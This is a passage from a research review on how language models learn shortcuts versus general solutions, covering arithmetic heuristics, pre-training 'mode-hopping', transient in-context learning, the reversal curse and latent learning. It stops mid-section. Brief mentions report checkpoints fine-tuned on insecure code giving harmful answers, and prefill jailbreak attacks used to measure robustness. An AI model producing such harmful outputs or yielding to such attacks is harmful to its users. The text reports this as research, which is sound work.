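*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp, but much of the evidence fits both. Kantamneni and Tegmark approximated the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with sums of waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. Replacing the real inputs with these approximations preserved roughly 75 percent of the performance. A neuron that responds only near the peaks of a wave resembles one of the partial rules. If the wave has a period of 10 in *a* + *b*, the neuron responds to sums with certain last digits, and if the period is 100, it responds to a range of sums. The model could therefore represent numbers as a helix, from which its neurons compute the partial rules.

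The two studies also covered partly different stages. Nikankin and colleagues' neuron analysis of GPT-J starts at layer 17, the first layer where probes could decode the answer. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the helix for the sum is nearly complete by then. If so, most of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues classified in GPT-J would belong to the stage that converts the sum into an answer. Neurons for ranges and digits would be useful at that stage however the model had computed the sum.

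Some findings do not fit the helix. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in Llama3-8B for subtraction results divisible by 8, but no weighted sum of waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 can single out the multiples of 8. The helix also did worse than the general nine-dimensional summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be one of several methods a model uses. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) also notes that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model.

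The remaining disagreement is about how the model first forms the sum. Removing small groups of neurons from GPT-J's layers 14 to 16, which come before the point where probes can read the answer, could help settle it. If those layers perform a rotation, each removal should slightly distort the angle for many pairs of numbers, and the damage should rise and fall smoothly around the circle. If they contain lookup rules, removing the neurons for 6 + 9 should cause errors when the numbers end in 6 and 9, but not when they end in 5 and 9 or 7 and 9.

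A weaker test is whether a model computes each digit separately. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate groups of MLP neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds digits, and intervening on a group selectively changed the corresponding digit. But rotation on circles with different periods could also produce separate groups.

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* extends the idea from arithmetic to neural networks in general. It acknowledges that some versions of this hypothesis are unfalsifiable, because a large enough collection of rules can reproduce any computation. It also warns that researchers find simple rules more easily than complex structures, which biases the evidence toward heuristics.

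### Why training might build a collection

One possible explanation is that each partial rule lowers the loss by itself, whereas a complete algorithm may lower it only once all its parts exist. Suppose a model has to choose among 200 equally likely answers. With no information about the sum, its loss is ln 200 = 5.30. A rule that gives only the last digit leaves 20 candidates and a loss of 3.00. A rule that gives only the block of ten containing the answer leaves 10 candidates and a loss of 2.30, and the two rules together bring the loss to zero. Even the single fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5, which applies to 2 percent of sums, counting both orders, lowers the average loss by about 0.05.

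Suppose an algorithm has four parts, and its effect on the output is the product of their strengths. The gradient for each part is then proportional to the product of the other three strengths. If every part starts at a strength of 0.1, that product is 0.001, compared with 1 for a rule with only one part, so gradient descent initially strengthens the simple rule a thousand times as fast. By the time the algorithm could be useful, the simple rules may have removed most of the error that would have strengthened it, as in gradient starvation.

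Nikankin and colleagues' observations of training are compatible with this explanation. They examined Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic accuracy, to step 143,000. The final set of rules formed gradually. At every checkpoint, removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to the problem reduced accuracy to nearly zero, so they saw no sign of an earlier mechanism that the rules had replaced. But training could also build a set of rules because it requires less total weight than an algorithm, and these observations can't distinguish between the two explanations.

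A weakness of this explanation is that parts of a general algorithm can be useful too. A circle with period 10 gives the last digit even if the model has no other circle. In column addition, 55 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits produce no carry, so a model that ignores carries gets the tens digit right in 55 percent of two-digit sums. Incremental gain therefore favors partial rules only over algorithms whose parts are of little use by themselves.

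Researchers could test the explanation by training a model that already has all but one part of an algorithm. If incremental gain is the main cause, training should add the missing part. If training builds a collection of rules anyway, the cause is more likely the weight each solution requires or the mix of problems in the training data.

### Larger and reasoning-trained models

Nikankin and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama3-70B, where removing applicable neurons had a stronger effect than in Pythia-6.9B or GPT-J. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) later tested whether the rules depend on how a problem is written, by giving three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. The smallest model got 21 percent of multiplications right when they were written as symbols, but 73 percent when they were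 written as code.

Even so, a common core of neurons was important in all three formats. The researchers took problems that a model solved in code or words but not in symbols, and copied the core neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 percent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 percent of the multiplications, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. The formats therefore share the neurons that promote the answer. But the copied activity already contained the correct answer, so the experiment cannot show why the model failed to compute it from the symbols.

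Evidence on the strongest models comes mostly from their mistakes. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models from 2025 to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Two mistakes were common: misaligning the two numbers, and getting a carry wrong where a column added up to 9 or 10. Together they accounted for 63 percent of GPT-5's errors, 88 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

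A rough estimate of size would be least reliable at borderline carries, so these errors could come from partial rules, but the outputs alone are not enough to establish that. The carry errors were often close to independent of one another. If they are independent and a model has a 2 percent chance of error at each borderline carry, it gets a sum with 15 of them right about 74 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code. These results do not show what newer models can do.

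Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, seems to strengthen arithmetic features that the model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified features that were active in a model's rare correct answers before this training and stronger afterward. Removing them from the trained model lowered its accuracy on grade-school math problems from 35.8 to 24.2 percent. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

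Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, followed Olmo-3-7B-Instruct through supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Probes could read the carries about equally well after the first and last stages. Dalton also replaced some of the model's internal activity to change a carry, then checked whether the answer changed as column addition predicts. The more successful of two replacement methods worked in 1.6 percent of cases after the first stage and 12.5 percent after the last. The interventions may have missed the right place. The model could also be computing size and last digit separately, in which case a probe could derive the carry from them even if the model never uses it.

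Training had a clearer effect on the written steps. Dalton gave each version of the model the steps that the others had written and asked for the final answer. All three versions were most accurate with steps from the version trained by reinforcement learning. In that version, blocking attention to statements about carries changed later predictions more than blocking attention to randomly chosen statements did. Reasoning training may leave the partial rules in place and make the model better at using the school method in writing, where each step is a sum small enough for those rules to handle.

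## Language model pre-training: switching between shallow patterns and general solutions

The arithmetic rules in Pythia-6.9B formed gradually during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Whether a model applies its arithmetic to a given prompt can change much faster. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four models throughout pre-training on prompts that contain both a real task and a shallow pattern. The models often switched back and forth between doing the task and following the pattern, even after trillions of tokens of training, which the researchers call "mode-hopping."

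They used OLMo3, with 7 or 32 billion weights, and Apertus, with 8 or 70 billion, because the developers of both published their training data and many checkpoints (hundreds for OLMo3 and more than 40 for Apertus). The training text was in random order throughout the stage they studied, so no checkpoint came after a planned change in the data. The models also trained for 9 to 90 times as long as a common rule for efficient use of computing power recommends, so too little training cannot explain the switching.

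### One prompt with two possible answers

In the "answer+1" test, the prompt contains 32 solved problems whose answers count up from 1 to 32: 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2, 192 − 189 = 3, and so on. The next problem is 68 − 62. Continuing the count gives 33, and subtracting gives 6. OLMo3 32B got 81 percent of such problems right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion.

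This is one version of the third of six tests:

| What the prompt contains | Tempting answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with swapped labels, then a favorable review | Positive | Negative |
| Four algebra problems with the answer 83, then 89 = 73 + *a* | 83 | 16 |
| Problems whose answers count upward, then 68 − 62 | 33 | 6 |
| Obvious truths and falsehoods, then "Silver is a better conductor of electricity than copper" | False | True |
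| A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more; the price of the ball? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| About 90 facts that fit one historical figure, then a question about that person's doctor | None fixed in advance | The doctor's name |

Larger models did the actual task more often. On a letter-counting version of the repeated-answer test, OLMo3 7B scored near 0 percent throughout pre-training. The 32B model often counted the letters correctly but sometimes suddenly stopped doing so.

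The last test measures separately whether the model has a representation and whether it uses it. From 2 trillion tokens onward, OLMo3 32B could name Adolf Hitler from the listed facts about 90 percent of the time. Its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as the name of his doctor, still moved between 20 and 95 percent from one checkpoint to the next. But the test has only five questions per person, so a change on one question can shift the accuracy by 20 points.

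Fine-tuning results varied between checkpoints too. The same training on insecure code made some checkpoints more likely to select harmful answers to unrelated questions and others slightly less likely.

### Noise, metrics and optimization

Wen and colleagues also ran ten ordinary benchmarks, including math word problems and the film reviews with their usual labels, on the same checkpoints. Accuracy on these was stable, which suggests that the swings do not reflect general instability in the models. In all the tests except the one about historical figures, they compared the probabilities of fixed answers instead of grading free text, so a badly formatted reply could not count as a mistake. They averaged the results over four random seeds.

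As in grokking, accuracy can make a small change look large. The swings remained when the researchers plotted the probability of the correct answer minus that of the tempting one, so they are not purely an artifact of accuracy. But this does not show that one computation replaced another. Suppose the correct answer is typically 1.55 times as probable as the tempting one at one checkpoint, and the tempting answer is typically 4.2 times as probable as the correct one at the next. If the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities has a standard deviation of 0.5 across problems, accuracy falls from 81 percent to about 0. Both computations could be running at both checkpoints, with a modest change in their relative strength.

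Another possibility is that the weights fluctuate from step to step, as they often do at high learning rates. Wen and colleagues trained OLMo3 32B checkpoints for one more step and found almost no change in the answers, even with a very large step. This rules out jitter between single steps but not slower oscillations, because neighboring checkpoints in the "answer+1" example are 20 billion tokens apart. Averaging the weights of five successive checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them, so oscillation around a stable average may explain part of the effect.

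### Competition for limited capacity

Wen and colleagues suggest that the cause is limited capacity. In their account, circuits for shallow patterns form early in training, and general circuits then have to compete with them for a limited number of components. In the version posted in May 2026, they say that the models switch between "distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits" and that the most recent training data determine which circuits win. In the abstract of the September version, they say only that the data may determine this, although they still make the stronger claim in the introduction. They don't identify the circuits in either version, so the competition remains a conjecture.

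One experiment directly supports the influence of recent data. Wen and colleagues continued training an OLMo3 32B checkpoint on text from the original run, selected by whether it had pushed the model toward the pattern or toward the arithmetic. Performance on "answer+1" became stable in the intended direction, whereas it kept swinging when the text was chosen at random. They describe the experiment as small and preliminary. It covers only one test and does not show what in the text made the difference.

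The effect is surprising because any two large random samples of the same text should be much alike. Small differences between them could decide the outcome only if the model was already nearly balanced between the two answers. A good test would be to repeat the original run with the text in a different order. If recent data are responsible, the drops should occur at other points in training. This is worth checking because *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* found that errors on individual tokens often rise or fall suddenly, and that these changes are surprisingly consistent across five training runs.

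The evidence on capacity is weaker. Larger models did the real task more often after training on the same number of tokens, as the explanation predicts, but each token takes more computation in a larger model. When Wen and colleagues compared models trained with equal computation, the larger ones had no advantage.

### General solutions need not be simple

If simpler solutions generalize better, a measure of a model's complexity should predict which checkpoints do the real task. Wen and colleagues tested several such measures. One of them, the effective rank, estimates how many directions a layer's activity uses:

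exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the activity along direction *i*. Activity spread evenly over ten directions has an effective rank of 10, while activity with 90 percent along one direction and 10 percent along another has an effective rank of 1.4.

For each measure, the researchers found the layer where it correlated best with the probability of correct answers across checkpoints. These correlations averaged 0.45 to 0.54. The September version gives a range of 0.35 to 0.56. Random numbers reached 0.4, because the best of many layers will correlate fairly well by chance. The effective rank correlated positively with good generalization at some layers and negatively at others. Even within one layer, checkpoints that generalized well could have a high or low rank.

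The May version concludes that researchers should be more skeptical of "any form of simplicity bias" as an account of generalization. The results justify skepticism only about these measures, which describe the spread of a model's activity or gradients on the test prompts. That spread may have little to do with the number of bits needed to describe a rule or the number of straight pieces in a decision boundary. In the "answer+1" test, though, the general solution probably is more complex, since adding 1 to the previous answer takes less computation than subtracting arbitrary numbers.

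Earlier work on BERT also links a general ability to rising complexity. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) that attention heads specializing in grammatical relations appeared within a short period of training. Soon afterward, the model began to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in difficult cases. The complexity of its activity fell during most of training but rose between these two events.

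Suppressing the specialized heads throughout training prevented the grammatical ability from developing. But suppressing them for only the first 3,000 steps gave a better model at 100,000 steps. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the heads compete with another useful strategy early in training. The benefit was no longer statistically significant after longer training.

### How far the toy prompts can be trusted

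What counts as "general" differs across the six tests. With swapped labels, a model has to follow the examples in the prompt even when they contradict what it learned in training, whereas in "answer+1" it has to ignore a regularity in the examples. A checkpoint that gave more weight to the examples might therefore improve on the first test and get worse on the second, without becoming more or less general overall.

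A checkpoint's performance on one dataset was also a poor predictor of its performance on another. On the swapped-label test, performance on two sets of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints, and the correlation between judging sentiment and judging topic was below 0.1. Performance on paraphrases of the same reviews was strongly correlated. Wen and colleagues suggest that the two sets of film reviews gave different results because their shallow cues differ in strength, with the longer reviews containing more words such as "happy" and "sad." Correlations were higher in larger models. The switching therefore seems to depend on the particular task and cue, and describing a whole checkpoint as general or shallow would be misleading.

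The prompts did help predict some results outside the test suite. Wen and colleagues selected two OLMo3 32B checkpoints, one from 4.5 trillion tokens into pre-training that did well on the suite and one from 4.9 trillion that did badly. After identical fine-tuning on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint answered 36.3 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly and the later one 29.8 percent. After general fine-tuning that included some safety examples, the earlier one withstood 53 percent, and the later one 21 percent, of attacks in which the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final pre-training checkpoint.

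Two deliberately chosen checkpoints cannot show how reliable such predictions are. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence that the last checkpoint is not always the best one to fine-tune. Once instruction-tuned, OLMo-1B scored over 2 percent worse on several benchmarks after pre-training on 3 trillion tokens than after 2.3 trillion.

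### What the training data reward

Shallow statistics can predict text fairly well. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the predictions of more than 1,400 checkpoints with three quantities: how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how similar its meaning is to the context. Together these explained up to 98 percent of the variation in the probabilities that the models gave to words. Predictions most closely followed the frequency of single words early in training, and of longer and longer sequences later. A model can predict well on average and still fail on the rare sentences where such statistics favor the wrong word.

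Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied which sentences lead a model to learn a grammatical rule instead of a shallow pattern. They trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can produce this question by moving either the first auxiliary verb in the sentence or the auxiliary of the main clause, and all the training questions fit both rules. The rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move," where moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

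The training data also included statements that the model only had to copy, and these determined which rule it learned for questions. When none of the copied statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the last example, all 50 training runs failed to learn the correct rule. When every copied statement had such a clause, most runs learned it. Every model reached 100 percent accuracy on familiar kinds of questions.

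Qin and colleagues attribute this to what the model needs in order to predict the next word. In "The keys to the cabinet are here," the verb agrees with "keys" even though "cabinet" is closer. When clauses of varying length separate subjects from their verbs, relying on short word sequences is an inefficient way to predict the verb, so it helps the model to learn a representation of the sentence's structure. The model can then apply that representation to questions, even though no question in its training data requires it.

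The variety of sentence structures had a separate effect. Qin and colleagues kept the number of copied sentences at 50,000 and varied the number of distinct syntax trees, diagrams of how the parts of a sentence fit together. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have the same tree. With intervening clauses in all the copied sentences, the results were:

- With fewer than 5 trees, models memorized. They applied the correct rule to structures they had seen but not to new ones.
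- With 5 to 20 trees, accuracy on the new kind of question rose and fell repeatedly during training.
- With 50 or more trees, training reliably settled on the correct rule.

Diverse training data does not guarantee that a model learns the right rule. When 99 percent of the copied sentences had no intervening clause, greater variety in the remaining 1 percent made models settle on the wrong rule. In these experiments, variety made memorizing less useful, and the kind of sentence determined which rule models learned instead.

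Mixing the two kinds of sentence also made training unstable. Runs that stabilized ended with either 100 or 0 percent accuracy on the new questions, and the others kept switching between the rules. This resembles the swings in OLMo3 and shows that such swings can occur without any change in the overall mix of training data, as long as the data support two rules about equally. But these models had a vocabulary of only 72 words and learned one or two tasks, so the large models may switch for a different reason.

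### In-context learning can appear and then fade

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. This ability, called in-context learning, is more general than memorizing answers because it also works with new labels. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that it can disappear with further training.

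The researchers trained transformers to label a handwritten character that followed eight labeled ones. Three of the eight came from the same class as the final character, so the model could copy their label. Each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could instead memorize it. To tell these strategies apart, the researchers tested the model with labels assigned at random for each sequence. Accuracy on this test rose early in training and later fell, while the training loss continued to decrease.

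This is roughly the reverse of grokking, and it is hard to explain by the total size of the weights each solution requires alone. Penalizing large weights made in-context learning last, which suggests that it requires smaller weights than memorizing the labels. Yet without the penalty, training replaced it with memorized labels. Singh and colleagues suggest that memorizing may allow a slightly lower loss, because in-context learning relies on attention, which matches the last character to the examples only imperfectly.

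Their experiments also give more direct evidence of competition for capacity than the comparison between large and small language models. In-context learning faded more slowly in wider networks. When the researchers trained networks on data that allowed only one of the two strategies, extra width consistently helped memorizing but not in-context learning. Reduced competition therefore probably caused the slower fading.

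The later paper *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) also found cooperation between strategies, using a two-layer transformer and two labeled examples in each sequence. A hybrid strategy replaced in-context learning. The network memorized which label belonged to each character but could find that label only if it appeared in the sequence.

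Both strategies used almost the same second layer, which finds a label in the sequence and copies it to the output. The attention heads in the first layer changed. At first, they linked each label to the character just before it. Later, they attended to the label itself, so the second layer could select it by its usual meaning. A model can therefore switch strategies without needing two separate circuits.

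The shared layer also explains why in-context learning appeared at all. Networks trained on data that only in-context learning could solve made little progress for a long time, but they learned quickly when the researchers gave them the second layer of a network that had already learned the hybrid strategy.

Singh and colleagues summarize the interaction in a small model with this loss:

(*E*₁ + μ) · *E*₂ + α|*a*|²|*d*|²

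*E*₁ is the error of in-context learning and *E*₂ is the error of the hybrid strategy. The vectors *a* and *d* represent the versions of the first layer that in-context learning and the hybrid strategy need, respectively, and both errors also depend on shared parts. The last term penalizes keeping both *a* and *d*. Learning *d* takes longer because it contains more numbers. In simulations, *a* grows first, but if μ is above zero, in-context learning alone cannot bring the loss to zero, and *d* eventually replaces *a*. If μ is zero, in-context learning remains.

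This suggested that in-context learning would persist if its disadvantage were removed. The researchers made the relevant example in each sequence identical to the character the network had to label, which made matching easy. In-context learning then persisted in the small network and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one. It appeared first because the network learned it faster, but it lasted only when its final loss was as low as the competing strategy's.

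### Surface patterns can block attention

Attention can also delay a general solution by excluding the tokens that solution depends on. Zhao and Du (2026) studied this in computer code in *Syntax vs. Semantics*. Punctuation in code is frequent and easy to predict, but working out a variable's value may require finding the line that defined it.

An attention head gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The gradient for a token's score is proportional to its current weight. Suppose the head gives nearly all its weight to a punctuation mark. If the mark's score is 5 higher than that of the variable's definition, the definition's weight is about e⁻⁵, or 0.7 percent. If the difference is 10, the weight is about 0.005 percent. The head then receives almost no signal to attend to the definition, even if the model's error is large. Zhao and Du call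 this gradient starvation, but it differs from the earlier cases, in which the shortcut removed the error itself.

In one experiment with a small transformer trained on synthetic code, gradients for variable names stayed low at first and then rose sharply as the model learned to use the variables. Blocking the gradients from punctuation and keywords, or removing those tokens from the data, made this happen sooner. The interventions show that learning the surface patterns slows the learning of variables. They do not isolate attention as the cause, because either intervention could also free capacity for tracking variables.

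Zhao and Du then fine-tuned existing models with an extra loss term that rewards selected attention heads for attending to a variable's definition. On a task of filling in missing variable names in Python, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 33.5 to 36.2 percent, compared with 34.3 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. A similar method for linking pronouns to nouns raised the model's score on a language benchmark to 89.6 percent, compared with 86.3 percent with ordinary fine-tuning.

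## Fine-tuned facts: recalled in one form, or used in place of the supplied text

Pre-training text repeats many facts in different words and orders. Fine-tuning data may give a new fact in only one order, and the model may then recall it only in that order. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known example, in which models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" could not answer questions that mention B and ask for A.

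### Learning "A is B" but not "B is A"

The researchers used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time," and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about them. For 30 celebrities the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it always came after. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model answered new questions correctly, in percent:

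| Order in the training sentences | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

Given a description that had always followed its name in training, the model also assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. The training data included 30 facts in both orders, which might have taught the model that such sentences are reversible, but the failure persisted. Changing the model size or training settings did not help, nor did using a dataset more than ten times as large.

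Yet GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact when the sentence stating it is in the prompt. Prompting can therefore elicit the general procedure, but a model does not apply it to a fact stored in its weights.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the two names appeared in each order in the training data.

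Later models do better on real facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Of the facts GPT-5 could reproduce in their original passage, it recalled 82.9 percent when asked in the original direction and 74 percent in reverse. Letting it reason before answering narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. But the training data may well contain many of these facts in both orders, so the smaller gap does not show that newer models can reverse a fact they have seen in only one order.

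Invented facts give a cleaner test. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on facts about fictional celebrities. The model still failed on reversed questions, even with 16 attempts at each. They then trained it to reason before answering. It went through the names it remembered, recalled each one's description, and compared that with the description in the question. This uses only the name-to-description direction it had learned. Accuracy improved but remained well below that of a model with all the facts in its prompt.

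The same strategy offers another explanation for one of Calderon and colleagues' results. They found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice tests, and concluded that models do learn the association in both directions. But a model that sees the candidate names can check each one in the original direction, without any reverse association.

### Why the update works in one direction

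The cause is easiest to see in a model simplified to a table of scores, with one column for each cue and one row for each possible continuation. In training on the sentence about Daphne Barrington, the model predicts the description from her name. If it gives the description a probability of *p*, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η raises the description's score in the name's column by η(1 − *p*) and lowers the other scores in that column. To answer a question that mentions the description, the model uses the description's column. The training prediction didn't use those scores, so their gradient is zero, and they stay the same however often training repeats the sentence.

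In a real network the columns share weights, so an update to one could affect another. The unchanged probabilities in GPT-3 suggest that any such effect was small. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer. After training only on facts in the forward direction, the model gives the correct name the same score as every other name when tested in reverse.

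They also created the reverse path without training on any reversed fact, by adding sentences that link each entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice." A language model with 1 billion weights then answered up to 50 percent of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none before.

The explanation is again a preference for solutions with little total weight. In their one-layer model, gradient descent favors the table with the smallest sum of singular values, a measure of its overall size. Suppose there is one name and one description, the forward entry has to be 1, and the reverse entry is *r*. If the other two entries are zero, the sum is 1 + |*r*|, which is smallest at *r* = 0. The added sentences require those two entries to be 1 as well. For *r* up to 1, the sum is then

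√(4 + (1 − *r*)²)

which is smallest at *r* = 1. The same preference that leaves the reverse path empty now fills it.

Other remedies make the model predict the name. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forward and backward. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, instead hid parts of the training sentences and had models restore them. On the fictional celebrities, BERT then reached 86.4 percent accuracy in the reversed direction, and Gemma 3 reached 45 percent. When the researchers never hid the name, accuracy fell to zero.

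Coda-Forno and colleagues found little evidence that their successful models had formed a single representation of each fact. The internal activity for a fact and for its reverse remained far apart, as if training had stored them separately. But the researchers measured this activity where the model predicts the missing word, and that word differs between the two directions, so the two directions could still share a representation at some earlier point.

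### The same facts in the weights and in the prompt

Models make several kinds of inference, including reversal, more reliably from information in their prompt than from information they were fine-tuned on. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either by fine-tuning or in the prompt. They used invented names and nonsense words so that the model could not already know the answers.

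| Test | After fine-tuning | With the training data in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing descriptions of fictional celebrities | Near zero | Nearly perfect |
| Reversing comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Worse than with the prompt | Better, but by a smaller margin |
| Drawing a conclusion from two statements | Somewhat above chance | Much better |
| Reversing facts within a hierarchy of 110 categories | Above chance | Better |
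| Inferring the properties of a category from its parent category alone | Poor | Hardly better |

On the celebrity test, the fine-tuned model scored below the 25% expected from guessing. In the training data, half the celebrities appeared only with the name first, while the others also appeared with the name last. The model always preferred the names from the second group, whatever the description. It had learned which names tend to come at the end of a sentence, a heuristic that lowers the training loss but gives the wrong answer to every question in this test.

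In the hierarchy, fine-tuning may have worked better because the model could also use related facts to reach the answer. For example, a model might have to infer that eagles are birds from "birds include eagles." If it has also learned that eagles have wings, the association between wings and birds favors the right answer without the model having to reverse the original statement.

Lampinen and colleagues then gave a language model the training data in its prompt, had it write out inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. On the celebrity reversals, accuracy rose to about the level reached with the data in the prompt, and on several tests in the hierarchy it rose above that level. The original data already contained this information, but the model had to be trained to predict it explicitly. The benefit was limited to the facts that the added inferences covered. Chaudhry and colleagues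 tested a second set of facts for which they had added no inferences. On these, the method did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, whereas a model trained to reason about the first set also improved on the second.

### Latent learning

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, connect these failures to an old finding about rats. When the rats were neither hungry nor thirsty, they ignored the food and water in a maze, but once they became hungry or thirsty, they ran straight to the right place. Latent learning means acquiring information that is irrelevant to the current task but may be useful in a later one.

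Their simplest test uses 4,096 codebooks, each of which assigns output symbols to 40 input symbols. They trained a transformer from scratch on the codebooks' full definitions and many messages encoded with them. Some codebooks had entries that appeared in the definition but never in an encoded message. The model could reproduce these codebooks' definitions, and it could encode messages that required the held-out entries if the definition was in the prompt. Without the definition in the prompt, its accuracy on such messages was close to zero.

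In a second test, the same kind of model learned 20,000 facts about 1,000 entities, along with the reversals of all but 200 of them. It still could not reverse the remaining 200. A general rule for reversing facts would shorten a description of the data. Naming one of 1,000 entities takes about 10 bits, so if each relation pairs entities one to one, storing the 19,800 reversals separately takes almost 200,000 bits that the rule would save. But applying the rule to facts in the weights requires finding the entity whose entry leads to a given answer, which is hard for a network that looks up entries by their cue.

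Models did very well on both tests once the researchers put a relevant training document in the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones, during both training and testing. This retrieval also helped in mazes where a model had to reach objects it had often passed but never had as a goal, although it was still much worse at reaching these than at reaching familiar goals. The researchers chose the relevant document themselves, so the experiments show that models can use such a document but not whether they can find it.

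Models also had to learn to use what they retrieved. When no single training document contained both a fact and an inference from it, accuracy with retrieval was only about 12 percent on the reversals and 6 percent on the codebooks.

Recall can depend on the text that preceded a fact during training. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on a passage answered questions less accurately when the relevant fact appeared later in the passage. The decline was steeper in larger models, and more training steps did not remove it.

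### When models infer unstated facts

Fine-tuned models sometimes draw conclusions that no training document states. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the premises are not in the prompt. In one early experiment, the training documents stated that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and, separately, that Latent AI makes Pangolin. When prompted to act as Latent AI's chatbot, the model answered in German. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) lists other cases, including models that learned to choose risky options and could then describe themselves as risk-taking.

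The Pangolin result is compatible with the reversal curse, because the associations from the company's name to the chatbot and from the chatbot to German both run in the same direction as in the training sentences. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues suggest that such chains of association may be enough to explain the result, and add that success rates in these experiments are usually low.

Association can also produce false conclusions. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, found that five language models readily linked a newly learned fact to an implication, whether or not the two were causally related. If people in the training data who live in Japan also speak Japanese, a model may correctly infer the language of someone it knows only to live there. The same mechanism produces an error if the two properties appeared together by coincidence. This kind of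 generalization can therefore rely on shortcuts, as an image classifier can.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that GPT-4o used facts it had learned about fictional chatbots to infer which of them had produced examples in its training data. This is harder to explain as a chain of facts recalled in the trained order, because going from a behavior to the chatbot's name looks like a reversal if the facts gave the name first. The effect did not occur for every behavior, and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of it.

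Fine-tuning can also teach a model a new way to use facts it already has. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026), a pretrained model could not infer from the examples in its prompt which attribute to recall for another subject. After fine-tuning on such prompts for half of the subjects, it could also do this for the other half. Fine-tuning only had to improve the model's access to facts already in its weights.

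### Memory in place of the supplied text

Making stored facts easier to use is a disadvantage when the prompt contradicts them. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) studied this during instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses. They gave models passages with false information, for instance that the capital of France is Lyon, and measured how often the answers followed the passage. For Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, the share rose from 30 percent to 60 percent early in training, then fell to around 35 percent. Scores on standard benchmarks, including one for reading comprehension, kept improving. The same rise and fall occurred in two other model families and on three instruction-tuning datasets.

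Goyal and colleagues tested several explanations on one of these datasets, Alpaca:

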